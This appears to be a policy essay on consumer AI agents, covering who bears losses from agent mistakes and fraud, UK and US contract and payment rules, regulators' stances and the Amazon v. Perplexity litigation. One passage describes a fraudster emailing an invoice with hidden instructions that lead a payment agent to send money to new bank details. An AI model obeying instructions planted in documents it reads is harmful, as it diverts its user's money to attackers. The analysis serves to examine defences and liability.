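Fraudsters can deceive software that people rely on even without hidden instructions. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary by Arzu Abbasova for the defence and security think tank RUSI, describes the case of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe company that went into administration in January 2026. Its buyer took down the website, and fraudsters put up copies to catch customers still searching for it. In June a scam-checking service reported that ChatGPT was including some of the copies in its shopping answers. A person still had to decide to buy there, but an agent with permission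 to buy would remove that last check.

An outsider could deceive an AI agent, a risk with no real equivalent in device control. Someone could break into an aggregator's computers, but that is an attack on the company, and it does not get easier as a household delegates more. People's willingness to let a utility act for them is therefore less reassuring when applied to agents, because the danger does not come from the party they agreed to trust. Override is also a weaker safeguard, because the customer may see nothing wrong until the money has gone. Firm limits become more valuable, since a spending cap enforced by a bank or card company still holds after someone has fooled the agent.

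### Who answers for a mistake

Investor-owned utilities, which serve most American customers, generally need a state commission's approval for their rates and programmes, and customers can complain to the commission in public. Publicly owned utilities such as Sacramento's usually answer to a local board instead. This public oversight is slow. After the Baltimore emergency, Maryland's commission took until the following March to publish its list of failings and remedies. The oversight also has gaps, since EnergyHub in Texas and Renew Home across the country have controlled thermostats under private terms of service. But it gives angry customers a place to complain and puts a good deal of evidence on the record.

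No public body approves the terms of an AI agent in this way. British regulators have come closest. The CMA spoke to Meta for several weeks before the Muse launch, and Meta changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers, though the CMA has not said how. The CMA wants companies to explain an agent's risks both at sign-up and during use, make the agent easy to control, and avoid terms that surprise people about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meeting those demands would have dealt with several of the complaints in Texas and Baltimore.

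Meta approached the CMA before launching, but not every company has been as open. The CMA belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) with the regulators for finance, data protection and communications. In October the forum published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), which sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. In November it wrote to ministers with its expectations of firms (DRCF, 2026). In the letter, quoted in Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026), the forum complained that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

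### Whom an agent's contract binds

In the United States, an agent can probably commit its user to a purchase that nobody reviewed. All but one of the states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. In the Massachusetts version, the General Court's *Section 14* allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

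According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the act also lets an individual avoid a transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, and a company cannot remove this right through its terms. The uniform text is narrower than that summary. It covers only errors that an individual makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and the individual must report the error promptly and not benefit from the goods. This clearly helps a customer who types 11 instead of 1 into a shop's automated checkout that has no review screen. It is much less certain to help someone whose own agent misread a clear request.

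The rule gives companies a legal reason to show confirmation prompts. But it requires only that customers have a chance to correct an error, and people often approve prompts without reading them. A prompt could therefore prevent few mistakes while making it easier to hold customers to the mistakes they make.

Even when a contract clearly exists, its terms may be in doubt. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* describes an agent that buys a replacement filter. If the shop's terms require arbitration, a later dispute may depend on whether the customer accepted that clause, and whether the acceptance was the customer's original set-up or the agent's click. There was similar doubt about the Texans who had tapped "Sign Me Up" and forgotten it, but in the filter example no human ever saw the terms.

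*The Load-Bearing Word*, a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish, describes a memorandum sent to the act's drafters before it passed. The memorandum proposed treating an agent's operations as its user's acts, with defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". These defences would protect the user at the expense of the shop, which may have filled the order in good faith. According to the same newsletter, the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin take a harder line, holding that whoever deploys a contracting agent cannot avoid responsibility by pleading ignorance of what it did. That rule is fair to a company that chose and tested its software, but harsh on a household that can do neither.

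Both positions leave out the agent's maker, who can best prevent the mistake. The customer could stay bound to the shop and recover the loss from the maker. *Agentic AI and consumers* suggests something similar when it lists liability for acts outside the customer's instructions among the safeguards for its imaginary shopping service. Some companies instead use disclaimers to put all responsibility on users. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that American courts might find the most one-sided disclaimers unconscionable and refuse to enforce them.

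British law is clearer about a business that uses an agent to deal with its customers. The CMA's guidance holds the business responsible for the agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The guidance does not settle whether a customer must pay a shop for something their own agent ordered by mistake.

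### Who bears the loss when an agent pays a fraudster

Abbasova tests Britain's payment rules on a hypothetical case. A very small business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent follows them. The owner never saw the payment and made no obvious mistake. The owner can ask the bank for the money back in two ways, but both are problematic.

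| Route | The owner's case | The obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of an unauthorised payment | Permission to settle invoices did not extend to following a fraudster's instructions | A payer can consent in advance, and the owner knowingly gave the agent authority to pay |
| Reimbursement for a payment made under deception, mandatory since October 2024 | A fraudster used deceit to redirect the money | The rules refer to deceiving a consumer, and the fraudster deceived software |

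As Abbasova points out, permission to pay known suppliers using verified bank details is much narrower than permission to choose whom to pay, and the rules do not specify which of these a customer gives when setting up an agent. The same problem arises in the EU, because the directive from which Britain took its rules on unauthorised payments uses the same test of consent.

American customers may be worse off. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, limits a consumer's losses from transfers that another person makes without authority. It excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave a card or password, until the consumer tells the bank to stop them. Someone who gave an agent their bank login could therefore be unprotected whether the agent counts as a tool, in which case the customer made the transfer, or as a person the customer let in, in which case the exclusion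 applies. The customer's best argument is that the fraudster who hid instructions in an invoice initiated the payment, but the rule does not address that situation.

The utility record is of little help on payments by AI agents, because a device-control event never moves a household's money. It does suggest that a broad permission given once is a poor basis for settling disputes years later. A customer who had approved a written list of payees would have a much better case than one who had only tapped "Allow".

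### Amazon and Perplexity

In the leading American case on shopping agents, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which signs in to a user's Amazon account and buys things there when the user asks. Amazon said the assistant breached its terms, degraded the shopping experience and created privacy weaknesses, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. It also complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law.

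On 9 March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet browser from entering customers' Amazon accounts. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon" (Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). On this view, Perplexity needed Amazon's consent as well as the customer's.

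The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out the order on 4 August. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the court concluded that the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. In September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case continues in the lower court.

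The decision concerns only one word in two computer-crime laws, and the court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions in other ways, for example in tort. The decision should not be read as holding that agents merely do what users tell them, and an assistant that chooses among products is still a delegate in the ordinary sense.

The ruling gives customers more freedom to choose an agent but may also leave them more exposed to legal claims. If the user is the one acting, a shop that objects may sue the user. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this in comments on McCarthy's post, and notes that the court said Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Households don't have this worry with uttility control, since nobody will sue them over how the utility ran their air conditioner.

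### Binding duties, or competition and contract

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), called for tougher regulation in July 2026 (PYMNTS, *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*, 2026). By October it was planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). It has since warned technology companies that they may need its authorisation if their agents make payments or give financial advice (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026). It has also asked financial firms to consider whether they should accept agents' payment instructions at all.

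Some lawyers are debating whether an agent's maker should owe its users a fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty that a trustee owes. This would restrict commissions, because a fiduciary generally cannot profit from the role without the other person's informed agreement. It might also end free, commission-funded agents, which some people would reasonably prefer to agents with a monthly fee.

States regulate utilities closely because households cannot choose another set of wires. Households can choose another AI agent, so there is a case for relying on competition. *Agentic AI and consumers* argues that "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" could hold back innovation, and recommends making it easy for people to move their data and preferences between agents. The Ninth Circuit raised a similar concern, writing that a ban on Perplexity's assistant "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost's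 *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Civil-liberties groups, including the Knight First Amendment Institute, also opposed Amazon's reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

However, competition restrains companies only over things that customers notice, and few people would switch agents because a kettle cost £2 too much. An agent that has learned someone's preferences over several years is also hard to replace if that person cannot transfer those preferences to a new one. Texas provides a rough test of how much customers' freedom to leave influences companies. Some participants quit angrily in 2021, but three years later the contract still set no limit on the number of events.

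The two camps disagree less than they appear to. The CMA opposes sweeping regulation but can impose very large fines for misleading customers. Companies have asked for rules that depend on how much autonomy an agent has, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). The camps disagree mainly about duties beyond honesty, such as loyalty, advance approval and paying for an agent's mistakes.

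Two such duties seem worth imposing now. An agent's maker should have to show any commission next to the recommendation it applies to, and cover the loss when the agent exceeds limits the customer has recorded. Showing commissions would improve competition, because people could compare agents on something they otherwise never see. Covering losses would cost careful companies little and give every company a reason to offer clear limits, which EnergyHub's contract never did.
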